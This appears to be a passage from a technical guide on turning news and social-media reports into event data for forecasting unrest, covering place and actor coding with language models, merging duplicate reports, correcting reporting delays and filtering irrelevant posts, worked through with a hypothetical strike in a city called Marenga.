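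One article that EMBERS processed was about Venezuelan students who planned a march for the following Sunday. EMBERS correctly chose Caracas as the location, with a confidence of 0.42, ahead of the nearby municipalities of Chacao and Baruta with 0.26 each. The article mentioned Baruta only because its mayor had criticised the police response. The word "Venezuela", which appeared in the names of a street and a university, also matched a town in Cuba (0.05). Because 0.42 is a low confidence, it makes sense to store the other candidates as well as the chosen place.

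Muthiah and colleagues use a distance-based location score that falls from 1 to 0 over 300 km. In March 2014 the average score was 0.81 for news and blogs (an error of 57 km), 0.89 for Twitter (33 km) and 0.93 for Facebook (21 km), where organisers usually enter the place themselves. For Colombian news the error was 120 km. The true errors are probably larger, because the matching rule excluded errors over 300 km from the average.

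*Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes places where something happens from places that a text merely names, as in "the Ambassador of Argentina". In its system, a language model searches GeoNames, a public database of places, selects an entry and records its reason. Language models did substantially better than older tools on the study's humanitarian documents, particularly for regions that those tools tend to neglect. But when the model flagged 1,534 names as not being places where something happens, human reviewers removed only 205 of them, so using the flags as an automatic filter would have discarded over 1,300 good locations.

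Published accuracy figures for place names can also mislead. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) cites a model that placed 90% of names within 161 km (100 miles), a common threshold in this field. Confusing Curitiba with Matinhos, as EMBERS did in the Paraná alert, counts as correct by that standard.

### Actors and actions

Different sources also use different names for the same actor. Journalists may write "the drivers' union", while its members use an acronym and the ministry uses a register number. In *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability*, Li, Qiao and Zheng (2025) had a language model reduce news to records of subject, action and object, and link each subject and object to DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" then share one identifier, which also makes duplicate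 events easier to merge. This works for presidents and large companies, but many of the 10,707 actors in the database behind *Lemonade* have no Wikipedia page, and a bus drivers' union in a port city probably wouldn't either. The Marenga team needs its own list of local actors, with every known alias and the dates of any splits or mergers.

Coding the action requires more than finding the right verb. EMBERS' phrase rules allowed for word forms and gaps, so a rule for "plan" and "protest" would match a sentence about students who "are planning a couple big protests". A separate statistical classifier then assigned the cause and the group. The coding must also distinguish a planned protest from one that takes place. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with PLOVER, a coding scheme based on CAMEO. PLOVER codes an activist's hunger strike as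 "threaten" when he announces it, "protest" when he carries it out and "yield" when he ends it after negotiations. In Marenga, an announced strike is evidence for the forecast, and a strike that happened is the outcome. If a program gives both the same code, the outcomes used to train the model will include strikes the union called off.

He and colleagues tested four open language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,033 examples in 15 categories. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the categories. Given only the category names, the models scored 0.46, the same as an older dictionary-based program. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the score to 0.63. Careful human design still mattered a lot, since an earlier system that used a language model to test hand-written statements in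 a fixed order scored 0.82.

The same study found that reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21% of the answers but barely changed overall accuracy (0.619 before, 0.625 after), so checking average accuracy would not reveal the difference. If a team edits its prompt or switches models halfway through a year, the counts of particular event types may jump for that reason alone. The team should keep the prompt and model fixed, or recode the whole archive when it changes either.

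### What language models get wrong

*Lemonade* has one of the broadest tests, with news in 20 languages and records based on ACLED's. The F1 scores below are percentages. A field counts as correct only if it matches the expert's entry exactly.

| Task | GPT-4o without training on the data | Best model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| Details such as place and deaths | 84.6 | 89.0 |
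| Actors | 45.7 | 82.7 |
| Whole record | 58.3 | 78.4 |

The trained model's high score for actors depends on their appearing in its training data. For actors that didn't, its score fell to 12.6, and no system scored above 30.4. That is a serious weakness for forecasting conflict, where a newly formed militia may matter more than an old one. Scores also differed between languages, which the average doesn't show. The trained model was weakest at identifying event types in Burmese and Somali. Almost every event in the Korean sample was a peaceful protest, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 98.8, well above GPT-4o's 85.6.

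GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so these scores are best read as a lower limit. Newer models may still make the same kinds of error, though. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what models do when an article lacks a fact such as the number of casualties. Most of the models identified only about a quarter of these gaps and made up a value for the rest. Invented casualty figures are especially harmful if the event definition has a threshold for deaths.

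Asking a language model more specific questions improves its accuracy. Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, used GPT-4o mini to read 235,000 scanned newspaper articles about violence in Colombia. The model was much more accurate when they asked whether the guerrilla group FARC was involved than when they asked who the attacker was. Li and colleagues also stored the context of each event so that a person could check the record, and used a second model call to test the output. They reran failed cases and discarded those that kept failing. Human review is still worthwhile where errors have serious consequences. In the study by Gu and colleagues, which used the Global Terrorism Database, suggestions from a model cut experts' coding time by 25%. The experts accepted 92% of the suggested countries but only 40% of the suggested locations.

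### Recognising one event in many reports

Anderson and colleagues ended up with 78,685 events, partly because several newspapers had often covered the same event. The easiest duplicates to find are copies of the same text. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) removed near-identical articles from GDELT's results, so each reprinted agency story appeared only once. Separate accounts of the same event are harder to detect because they may have few words in common.

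Gu and colleagues compared ways of grouping such accounts on 500 documents from February 2022, which experts had sorted into 371 events.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shared distinctive words | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Embeddings | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini comparing pairs | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The same, after splitting news digests | 0.65 | 0.66 |

An embedding represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In this method, a document joined a group if its similarity to any member exceeded 0.859. The groups were mostly correct but missed about half of the documents that belonged in them, which would make one event look like several. Splitting digests helped the language model because an article that summarises five attacks resembles reports of all five. Comparing pairs takes a lot of computation, since *n* documents form *n*(*n*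 − 1)/2 pairs, or 124,750 for these 500.

In Marenga the drivers stop work from Saturday 6 June to Monday 8 June. By 19 June the team has 40 articles, 300 posts and one ministry bulletin about the stoppage. These 341 documents form 57,970 pairs, but the team can avoid comparing most of them.

1. Collapse the copies. All 40 articles reprint one agency dispatch, often shortened. The dispatch contains 400 different five-word sequences. One newspaper's version contains 250, of which 240 are also in the dispatch. As a share of all 410 sequences in the two texts, the overlap is only 0.59. As a share of the shorter text it is 0.96, which identifies a copy. The 40 articles become one account with a list of 40 outlets.
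2. Sort the posts. Of the 300, 255 link to the dispatch or quote it, so the team attaches them to that account. The other 45 describe what the writers saw. There are now 47 items and 1,081 pairs.
3. Compare only items with the same city, compatible event types and dates no more than two days apart.
4. Match the actors. The team's list links the register number in the bulletin to the "municipal bus drivers" in the dispatch.

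The result is one record of a strike by municipal bus drivers in Marenga, with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | First available | What it adds | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6 June, 12:00 | Cause of the strike; "about 1,000" strikers | 40 articles and 255 posts, one account |
| First-hand posts | 6 June, 05:40 | No buses at the terminal or two depots | 45 posts |
| Ministry bulletin | 19 June | Stoppage from 6 to 8 June; 820 strikers | 1 |

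The team should keep both head counts, each with its source, because an average of 910 would match neither. Anderson and colleagues found a more serious conflict over a death in San Pablo, Colombia, in 2011. An official database lists it as an air force bombing, but a newspaper article about it mentions a preliminary forensic finding of four gunshot wounds. A program that kept only one value would have hidden the disagreement.

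The union's announcement on 4 June is evidence of a plan, so it stays in a separate record linked to this one. The number of copies can also go in its own column as a measure of public attention. If a model uses the number of copies as a count of strikes, it will rank one strike covered by a news agency above ten that only local papers reported.

Merging can also combine reports of different events. If metro drivers strike on the same Saturday and the list of actors contains only "transport workers", the system will record two strikes as one. This can also happen in a long dispute if a document can join a group by resembling just one of its members. An article about Monday's talks may resemble reports of both the strike and a later one that the talks failed to prevent, and so link the two.

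### Fitting records to places and periods

Each record finally has to go into a cell, such as one city in one week. Timestamps need converting to local time first, because a post marked 02:30 on Monday in universal time may have been written on Sunday evening in Marenga. The drivers' strike falls into two weeks, since one ends on Sunday 7 June and the next begins on Monday. The team forecasts whether there will be a strike "at some point" in the week, so both weeks count. But by Sunday evening everyone in Marenga knows that the drivers are on strike, so a forecast of 0.99 for the coming week takes no skill. The team should score new and continuing strikes separately, or its Brier score will make its warnings look better than they are.

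Putting data that covers longer periods into a weekly table doesn't make it more precise. A monthly price copied into four weeks is still one observation. A suitable model can combine inputs for a city, a province and a whole country, but the record should keep each input's original geographic level.

Places cause more trouble. The annotation rule in *Lemonade* is to record "the most specific place supported by the text", which may be a street or just a province. Even a record that names a village can be wrong, as Weidmann's comparison of Afghan records showed. If the true position is equally likely to be anywhere in a square cell with sides of length *s*, and the recorded position is off by a distance *d* (no greater than *s*) in a random direction, the chance that the record lands in the correct cell is:

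1 − 4*d*/(π*s*) + *d*²/(π*s*²)

For an error of 15 km, roughly the median in that comparison, this is 22% with 20 km cells, 65% with 50 km cells and 82% with 100 km cells.

Vague locations do more damage because the errors they cause aren't random. Software often gives an event known only by province the coordinates of the provincial capital. Suppose a province of 40 cells had 100 clashes, 10 of them in the capital's cell. Reporters gave exact places for 70, including 7 in the capital. If the software puts the other 30 in the capital, the capital appears to have 37 clashes instead of 10, and the other cells lose 27 of their 90. A model trained on these records will associate violence with features of the capital, such as paved roads and government offices, and this mistake will raise its score when it is tested against the same records.

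The safest remedy is to use vague records only for forecasts of the whole province. If the team needs smaller cells, it can divide the 30 vague clashes in proportion to the 70 with exact places. The capital has 7 of those 70, so it receives 3 of the 30, which gives the correct total of 10. The total is exactly right only because the example assumes that vague and exact reports are spread across the province in the same way. In practice, vague reports probably come more often from remote areas, so the capital would still receive too many. The team can test how much this error affects the forecasts by assigning the vague clashes to cells at random, giving remote cells more weight in some runs, and retraining the model each time. If the ranking of the most dangerous cells changes from run to run, the records can't support forecasts at that scale.

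## Measuring and correcting reporting delays

The newest cells in the Marenga team's table are always the least complete. On Sunday 7 June, the team has the news dispatch and the passengers' posts about the drivers' strike, but the ministry's bulletin won't arrive until 19 June. If ferry crews had also stopped work that weekend and only the ministry had noticed, the table would show no ferry strike for another twelve days. A model that uses the latest figures without correcting for this delay will keep showing a decline in unrest.

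Reporting delays can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. On 1 February 2022, Sweden's published figures suggested that daily COVID-19 deaths were falling, but figures from two months later showed that deaths had been rising at the time (Bergström, Günther and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*).

### Two dates for every record

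Every record needs both the date of the event and the date it entered the system. Without the second date, the team can't reconstruct what it knew on a past day, because later additions and corrections are mixed in with the data it had at the time.

Corrections need the same treatment. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes storing each value with the first and last dates on which it was current. Suppose the ministry lowers its count of strikers from 820 to 790 in its bulletin of 3 July. The table then holds:

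| Source | Strike began | Strikers | Current from | Current to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6 June | 1,000 | 6 June | (open) |
| Ministry | 6 June | 820 | 19 June | 2 July |
| Ministry | 6 June | 790 | 3 July | (open) |

The team recovers the vintage for a given date by selecting the rows whose "from" and "to" dates enclose it. For 14 June that gives only the news figure, and for 28 June it gives 1,000 from the news and 820 from the ministry. The team uses the "to" date only for this lookup and never as a model input, since on 28 June it would reveal that a correction was coming. The "from" date should be the day the team's own software collected the figure. If the software was down until 22 June, the team could not have used a bulletin published on 19 June in a forecast made on 21 June.

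Some publishers keep old versions of their data. ALFRED does this for US economic statistics, and *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a public health database with an "as of" feature for retrieving past versions. Ahmed warns that the oldest value in an archive may not be the first one published, because a series can enter the archive after many revisions. Other publishers, including ACLED, leave users to save old versions themselves. Each ACLED record has a timestamp, but ACLED changes it whenever anyone edits the record, so it can't show when the event first appeared in the data.

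### Delays in ACLED's weekly releases

For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, four researchers in Munich saved a copy of the data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025. They studied African countries with at least ten events in 2023. They compared each copy with earlier ones to find the week each new event first appeared, then counted the delay in weeks between the event and its first appearance.

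The copy of 30 June contained 445 events for the week of 17 June 2024. By 24 December the count for that week had risen to 870, so the first count included only 51% of the events recorded by then. Even 870 may be too low. More than half of all events appeared within two weeks, but only about 84% appeared within 20 weeks and 90% within 100. Much of the late data came from bulk uploads. On 28 January 2025, for example, ACLED added 3,901 old events in South Sudan from a single source. The researchers removed the largest of these batches and followed the remaining events for up to 20 weeks.

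They then used a discrete-time hazard model to find out what makes reporting faster or slower. The hazard is the probability that an event still missing from the dataset will appear in the coming week. An event that took four weeks to appear contributes four rows to the analysis, with the outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 1. An event still missing after 20 weeks contributes 20 zeros. For event *i* in week *t*, the hazard is:

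π = 1 − exp(−exp(η))

Here η is the sum of a week-by-week curve for the type of event and the effects of other factors, such as the kind of government. Adding a coefficient β to η multiplies the underlying rate of reporting by e^β. The coefficient was 0.173 for democracies and −0.207 for autocracies that hold elections, both relative to closed autocracies, so their rates were about 1.19 and 0.81 times as high. If a missing event in a closed autocracy has a 30% chance of appearing this week, that chance would be 35% in a democracy and 25% in an autocracy that holds elections. Internet access raised the rate by only about 5%, and national income made little difference once the model accounted for the other factors.

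Events with more deaths generally appeared sooner, as did events in countries with less government censorship. But delays were longer where journalists censored themselves less. The researchers suggest that self-censorship may keep some events out of the news instead of delaying them. If so, short delays where self-censorship is common don't show that coverage is complete, and correcting for delays won't recover the missing events.

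Protests appeared quickly by any measure. Battles were also among the faster types in the raw data, but among the slowest in the model, which adjusts for differences between countries. One likely reason is that battles are concentrated in countries with many deaths, where events of any type tend to appear quickly. For a forecast about one country, the useful figure is the delay for battles in that country.

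Reporting delays can differ greatly between countries. In Sudan, events were most likely to appear in the first five weeks. In Cameroon, for most event types, the chance that a still-unreported event would appear peaked around week 13. Reporting in Cameroon was slowest for events about 245 km from the capital and faster for those nearer or farther away, while in Sudan distance hardly mattered. Correcting for delays with an African average would probably add too few missing events in Cameroon and too many in Sudan. The researchers fitted this more detailed model only to these two countries, and they describe the delays without correcting for them.

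### The basic correction

Suppose *N* events happened in a certain week, counting only those that the source will report sooner or later. If each has a probability *F* of having appeared by now, the expected number of reports so far is *N* × *F*. Dividing by *F* gives the correction:

Estimated final count = reported count / share usually reported by that age

Take a country where the share is 0.51 after one week, 0.70 after two and 0.85 after three. The last three weeks currently show 85, 70 and 51 clashes:

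| Age of the week | Reported so far | Usual share | Estimated final count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 85 | 0.85 | 100 | 4.2 |
| Two weeks | 70 | 0.70 | 100 | 6.5 |
| One week | 51 | 0.51 | 100 | 9.8 |

The raw counts fall by 40%, but the estimates don't fall at all. The apparent decline is entirely an effect of the reporting delay.

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. If events appear independently of each other, the reported count follows a binomial distribution with variance *NF*(1 − *F*). Dividing the count by *F* divides the variance by *F*², so the standard error is:

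√(*N*(1 − *F*)/*F*)

For the latest week this gives a 95% range of about 81 to 119, which is too wide to detect a real change of 15%. If only a tenth of the events had appeared, the standard error would be 30. The true uncertainty is larger because events often arrive in batches and the shares are themselves estimates. For example, if the right share for the latest week is 0.45, then 51 reports imply 113 clashes.

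Division is no help with rare events, because zero divided by any share is still zero. Transport workers in Marenga strike in 10% of weeks. Suppose the team's list includes 60% of strikes by the end of the following week, and it shows none for last week. The probability that there was one anyway is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.043

The team should therefore enter 0.04 for last week instead of a confident zero.

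*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for reporting delays in a database of incidents involving AI, including deepfakes. The correction removed a false drop in incidents in late 2025. Of the incidents since 2021, 97.7% entered the database within four months. The median delay was one day but the mean was 17 days, so the median can be a poor guide to how long the slowest reports take.

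### Filling in the reporting triangle

The shares come from saved vintages. Each row below is a week, and each column shows how many clashes had appeared by a given age. Recent weeks have blanks, so the known figures form a triangle. In this example, we assume that reporting is complete after four weeks.

| Week | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
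| 1 | 56 | 77 | 94 | 110 |
| 2 | 46 | 63 | 76 | 90 |
| 3 | 52 | 71 | 85 | |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | | |
| 5 | 51 | | | |

Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers haven't yet reported, and they fill in the missing figures with the chain ladder method. To estimate the growth from one column to the next, they take the weeks for which both figures are known and divide the later column's total by the earlier column's. From the first column to the second, the growth factor is (77 + 63 + 71 + 70)/(56 + 46 + 52 + 50), or 1.377. The next two factors are 1.209 and 1.176. The product of all three is 1.96, so the estimate for week 5 is 51 × 1.96, or about 100. The share of 0.51 used earlier is 1/1.96.

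The chain ladder scales up each week separately, so a few reports that arrive early by chance can produce a false surge. Bergström and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming that the true number of deaths seldom jumps from one day to the next. In their model, the number of deaths on day *t* that are reported *d* days later has mean λ*ₜ* × *pₜ,d*, where λ*ₜ* is the expected number of deaths that day and *pₜ,d* is the probability of that delay. The logarithm of λ*ₜ* equals the previous day's value plus a random change. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the binomial, so it handles reports that arrive in batches better.

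The delay part of the model uses hazards, as the ACLED study does. A weekly hazard is the probability that an event still unreported at the start of a week is reported during it. The share reported after several weeks is one minus the product of each week's probability of remaining unreported. With weekly hazards of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.50, the share reported after three weeks is 1 − (0.49 × 0.61 × 0.50), or 0.85. Sweden published no figures from Saturday to Monday, so the model sets the probability of reporting on those days to zero. Otherwise, the gap in reporting every weekend would look like a fall in deaths.

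InfoDengue, a Brazilian system for tracking dengue, uses a related model with effects for season and region. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (Xiao, Soares and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's formula, which also allows the delay pattern to differ between places. That would suit data like ACLED's, where one pattern can't fit both Cameroon and Sudan.

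### Expectation-maximisation

The number of events and the delays are hard to estimate together, because 51 reports could mean 100 events with about half reported or 60 with most reported. The expectation-maximisation algorithm deals with this problem by alternating between two steps. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) assumes that the number of events in each period follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and that each event has probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of being reported after each possible delay.

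1. Expectation: fill every blank in the table with its expected value, λ × *pⱼ*, using the current estimates.
2. Maximisation: treat the filled table as complete and estimate λ and the probabilities again, in two separate models.

For week 5, the estimate starts at λ = 51. For simplicity, this example keeps the first week's share fixed at 0.51. The first step adds 0.49 × 51 = 25 missing events, which raises the estimate to 76. Repeating the steps gives 88, 94, 97 and eventually 100, the same answer as dividing 51 by 0.51.

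The second step can use any predictive model, so both the number of events and their delays can depend on the region, the weekday or a holiday. The fit to the observed data improves at every round with standard regression models, but it can get better and worse by turns with machine learning. Wilsens and colleagues made neural networks more stable by starting each round from the previous round's weights. For XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, they kept the old trees and added new ones. In simulations with complicated, nonlinear effects, their methods beat the older regression version, and XGBoost also did best on COVID-19 cases in Argentina.

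A neural network can also learn the correction directly from pairs of provisional and settled figures. Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, combined such a network with a model of how disease spreads, and added data on searches, travel and either card payments or hospital admissions. The combined model's errors were about 20% lower than a standard network's in Bogotá, where the card payments were synthetic, and 82% lower in the United States. The size of the US gap suggests that the standard network was a weak baseline.

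### Indicators with different release dates

Economic indicators are also awkward because they are published on different schedules. Diesel prices come out daily, unemployment figures monthly and GDP quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends. The series in the team's table therefore end on different dates on any given Sunday.

Dynamic factor models treat the series as imperfect readings of a few hidden conditions, or factors. With one factor *f*, the model is:

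*xᵢ,ₜ* = *cᵢfₜ* + error

*fₜ* = *afₜ*₋₁ + random change

The first line links each indicator *xᵢ* to the factor, and the second carries the factor forward in time. Suppose *f* is economic stress in the region around Marenga, and the model's estimate at the start of the month is 0, with a variance of 1. A business survey then gives a reading of 2.0. If the survey's error variance is also 1, the estimate moves halfway to the reading, to 1.0, and its variance falls to 0.5. The estimate stays at 1.0 until the unemployment figure comes out two weeks later, and the missing value doesn't need to be filled in. The unemployment figure gives a reading of 0.4 on the same scale, 0.6 below the estimate, with an error variance of 0.5. The two variances are equal, so the estimate again moves halfway, to 0.7.

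Ahmed credits Giannone, Reichlin and Small with a framework for using staggered releases in this way, and Bańbura and Modugno with a method for estimating factor models whatever the pattern of missing values.

Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, deals with differences in frequency. To predict a monthly figure from weekly prices, an ordinary regression needs a separate coefficient for each week, and with daily prices it would need 20 or more. MIDAS replaces them with a curve that has one or two parameters:

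*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

In a simple version, each weight *wₖ* is proportional to e^(−θ*k*), where *k* is the number of weeks before the latest one, and the weights add up to 1. If θ is 0.5, four weekly price changes get weights of 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. Suppose the 6% rise in diesel consisted of increases of 3%, 2%, 1% and 0%, from the latest week to the earliest. The weighted average is 2.1%, higher than the plain average of 1.5% because the rise is speeding up. The formula needs few parameters because it assumes that older weeks matter steadily less, which would be wrong if unions usually took a month to react.

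In their basic forms, both methods assume that published figures are final and that missing ones are only late. Figures that later change also require a model of the revisions, and neither basic method accounts for releases that a government withholds permanently.

### Fast sources in place of slow ones

A fast source can partly replace a slow one if the two are related. COVID-19 patients often entered intensive care some time before they died, and Swedish hospitals reported admissions sooner than deaths. Bergström and colleagues tested two models that used admissions from 14 days earlier. The test covered 117 reporting days between October 2020 and May 2021. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. This score extends absolute error to forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes.

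| What the model used to estimate deaths | Score | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in deaths | 6.53 | 95.9% |
| Admissions instead of the trend | 7.04 | 88.5% |
| Trend plus the change in admissions | 6.28 | 95.0% |

Adding admissions to the trend improved the score by 3.9%, but replacing the trend with admissions made it worse. Adding reported cases didn't help. The relationship between admissions and deaths changed when vaccination began at the end of December 2020. Admissions fell faster than deaths, and the combined model underestimated deaths for about two weeks before it adapted.

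*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful early study of such signals. It covered 306 hospital regions in the United States from June to December 2020. The basic model predicted case rates one to three weeks ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The researchers then added five signals to it, one at a time. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

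Four of the five signals clearly improved the forecasts of case rates, though the gains were modest. Replacing the signals with random noise gave essentially no improvement, so the gains came from real information. The signals helped most when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google searches helped on average when cases were rising, which is when a warning is most valuable. But McDonald and colleagues treated the search data as available immediately, reasoning that nothing about searches makes a delay unavoidable. Google published the data at least a week late in 2020, so a health department at the time couldn't have had the same benefit.

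Some studies report much larger gains. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites one in which tweets about influenza cut the error of week-ahead forecasts by roughly 30%. How much a fast signal adds depends partly on how late the official data are. In *Dengue hospitalizations in Brazil*, Palmer, Motta and colleagues (2026) tested this in 27 regions, using doctors' searches for dengue in a clinical reference app. When hospital records were up to date, the most accurate model was more often one based on past hospitalisations, with or without climate data. When the researchers delayed the records by eight weeks, about the usual lag, the most accurate model was more often one that included the searches. The researchers chose the models' settings on the same data they used for testing, so the reported errors are probably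 too low, but the change in ranking makes sense.

Fewer than half of Brazil's dengue cases reach the official system within a week, at most 75% within four weeks, and fewer than 90% within nine. Xiao and colleagues avoided modelling these delays. Their simple models discarded the last four weeks of official counts and used current Google searches for "dengue" to help estimate recent cases. Including searches made the nowcasts more accurate. The method is easy to run, but it discards any useful information in the partial counts.

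Searches are less reliable on their own. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes how Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches, failed to forecast reliably. A later model called ARGO did better by combining searches with past official figures. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) found that several weak signals together detected outbreaks about as well as one better signal. This depends on the signals having different errors, since a single television report could raise all of them at once.

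A source that is too slow to be an input can still supply the outcomes that a model learns to predict. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google rainfall model trained to predict measurements from a satellite that returns to the same place only every two and a half days. For live forecasts, the model uses satellites that take measurements continuously. Marenga's ministry bulletins could likewise supply the outcomes, with news and posts as the live inputs.

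Agrawal and colleagues also compare forecasts by when people can use them. A leading European weather model takes hours to run, so its one-hour forecast comes out after the hour has passed. They therefore compare their own one-hour forecast with the European model's seven-hour forecast, the best available at that moment.

### Why final figures mislead a model

Training data should combine the most complete outcomes available with inputs that are as incomplete as they will be in live use. Suppose a developer instead trains a model on today's copy of an archive, in which every past week is complete. The model learns that next week's count is usually close to this week's. In live use, it receives a count of 51 for a week that will end up at 100, and it forecasts about 51 for the following week. A model that has learned to follow trends does even worse, because it projects a further fall from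 the sequence 85, 70, 51. Testing on the same archive would not reveal either problem.

This mistake affected a prominent result. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that an AI system for writing scientific software had produced forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations 11% more accurate than those of the US Centers for Disease Control's ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts. The ensemble had worked from first releases, while the AI system's forecasts used the corrected figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available figure had later changed:

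| Later change in the last available figure | AI system's error relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where revisions had barely changed the figures, the two were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the reported 11% gain. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the gain to the revised data, and their table supports this. The system itself was still good, and a later version came first for all three diseases in a real-time contest in the 2025/26 season.

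Final figures can also lead a developer to choose the wrong source. McDonald and colleagues found that using final figures made results look as much as 10% better. Two of the insurance signals performed about equally well on final figures, but the one with smaller revisions was clearly better on the figures available at the time.

The remedy is to build each training example from the data vintage available on its forecast date. Ahmed pairs those inputs with the outcome as it stood a fixed time after first publication, such as 180 days, and uses the example only once that time has passed. The model can then learn that a first count of 51 tends to end up near 100, but with a 180-day wait it can't learn from the last six months. If the team prefers to correct the inputs with a nowcast first, it has to correct the training inputs the same way, using only the vintages available on each forecast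 date.

### When the delays change

All of these corrections assume that reports arrive about as quickly as they used to. Suppose there are still 100 clashes a week, but a new press agency raises the share reported in the first week from 0.51 to 0.70. Dividing the 70 reports by the old share gives an estimate of 137 clashes, a false surge. If an internet shutdown instead lowers the share to 0.35, the same calculation gives 69, so clashes appear to have fallen.

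Conflict can change reporting delays. Events with more deaths tend to enter ACLED sooner, so a correction based on quieter months may exaggerate an escalation. A change in where events happen can also bias the correction. Suppose 80% of clashes in towns and 40% of those in villages appear within a week. If clashes are evenly divided between the two, the overall share is 60%. If villages come to account for three quarters of clashes, the share falls to 50%. Dividing by the old figure then gives an estimate of 83 clashes when 100 occurred, although reporting is no slower in either place. Separate corrections for towns and villages avoid this error. Swedish COVID-19 deaths had a comparable division between hospitals and elderly care. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* adjusts for it with a constant correction, which works only while the balance between the two stays about the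 same.

Developers have to decide how much past data to use when estimating delays. A longer window contains more reports but adapts more slowly to change. *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* describes methods that range from using only the last seven days of data to assuming constant delays for 12 weeks. Bergström and colleagues let the delay pattern shift every two weeks, but their model still missed some abrupt changes in the longest delays at the end of 2020.

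The next release usually helps to show whether events or delays have changed. If there really were 137 clashes in the latest week, then under the old pattern another 19%, or 26, should appear a week later. If only ten do, faster reporting is the more likely explanation. Until then, the team can run the forecast with both shares and see whether the difference would change anyone's decision. It should also keep a dated log of new sources, staff cuts, holidays and changes in the publishing schedule, so it knows when to start estimating the delays afresh.

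## Handling noise, manipulation and the loss of a source

Correcting for delays makes a count more complete, but the count may still measure the wrong thing. Of the 900 posts that named Marenga's bus company or transport union in one week, some may have been complaints about fares and others may have come from fake accounts. The platform could also stop supplying posts, and a model that treats the missing data as zero posts would then give the same forecast as it would for a calm city.

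### Irrelevant posts

The EMBERS developers used fixed rules to filter out irrelevant tweets. For their regression model, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compiled 614 words such as "riot", 192 phrases, and the names of politicians and parties in each country. The model used only tweets containing at least three of these keywords. The planned-protest model ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets to avoid false alerts.

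Both rules also discard useful posts. On the morning of the drivers' strike in Marenga, a passenger's post, "no buses AGAIN", would have failed the three-keyword test, although first-hand posts were the earliest evidence of the stoppage. A strike notice from a small union of ferry crews might never get 20 retweets, and waiting for a larger union's notice to reach 20 would reduce the lead time.

Fixed lists also miss new grievances, so another EMBERS model expanded its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected the tweets that contained them, and ranked the other words in those tweets by how distinctive they were. The top words became search terms for the next round, and the list usually settled after three to five rounds. Muthiah and colleagues report that in Venezuela in 2014 this model picked up protests over a toilet paper shortage, a topic few people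 would have listed in advance.

A growing keyword list can also pick up irrelevant words. In Spanish, "paro" can mean a strike, but "paro cardíaco" is a cardiac arrest, so a list that starts with "paro" might pick up "hospital" after a celebrity's heart attack. The team should save every version of the list, because a longer list raises the counts even when nothing else has changed.

Tuke, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Pachinko Prediction*, filtered much more strictly. To forecast protests in eight Australian cities, they collected about 350 million tweets over seven months. They kept only the 51,259 that were linked to one of the cities and mentioned a future date, or about one in 6,800. The date rule was essential because, when they counted tweets by the day of writing instead, news about past protests swamped any sign of future ones. They also trained a classifier on 7,898 hand-labelled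 tweets to recognise tweets about unrest, and its F1 score was 0.94.

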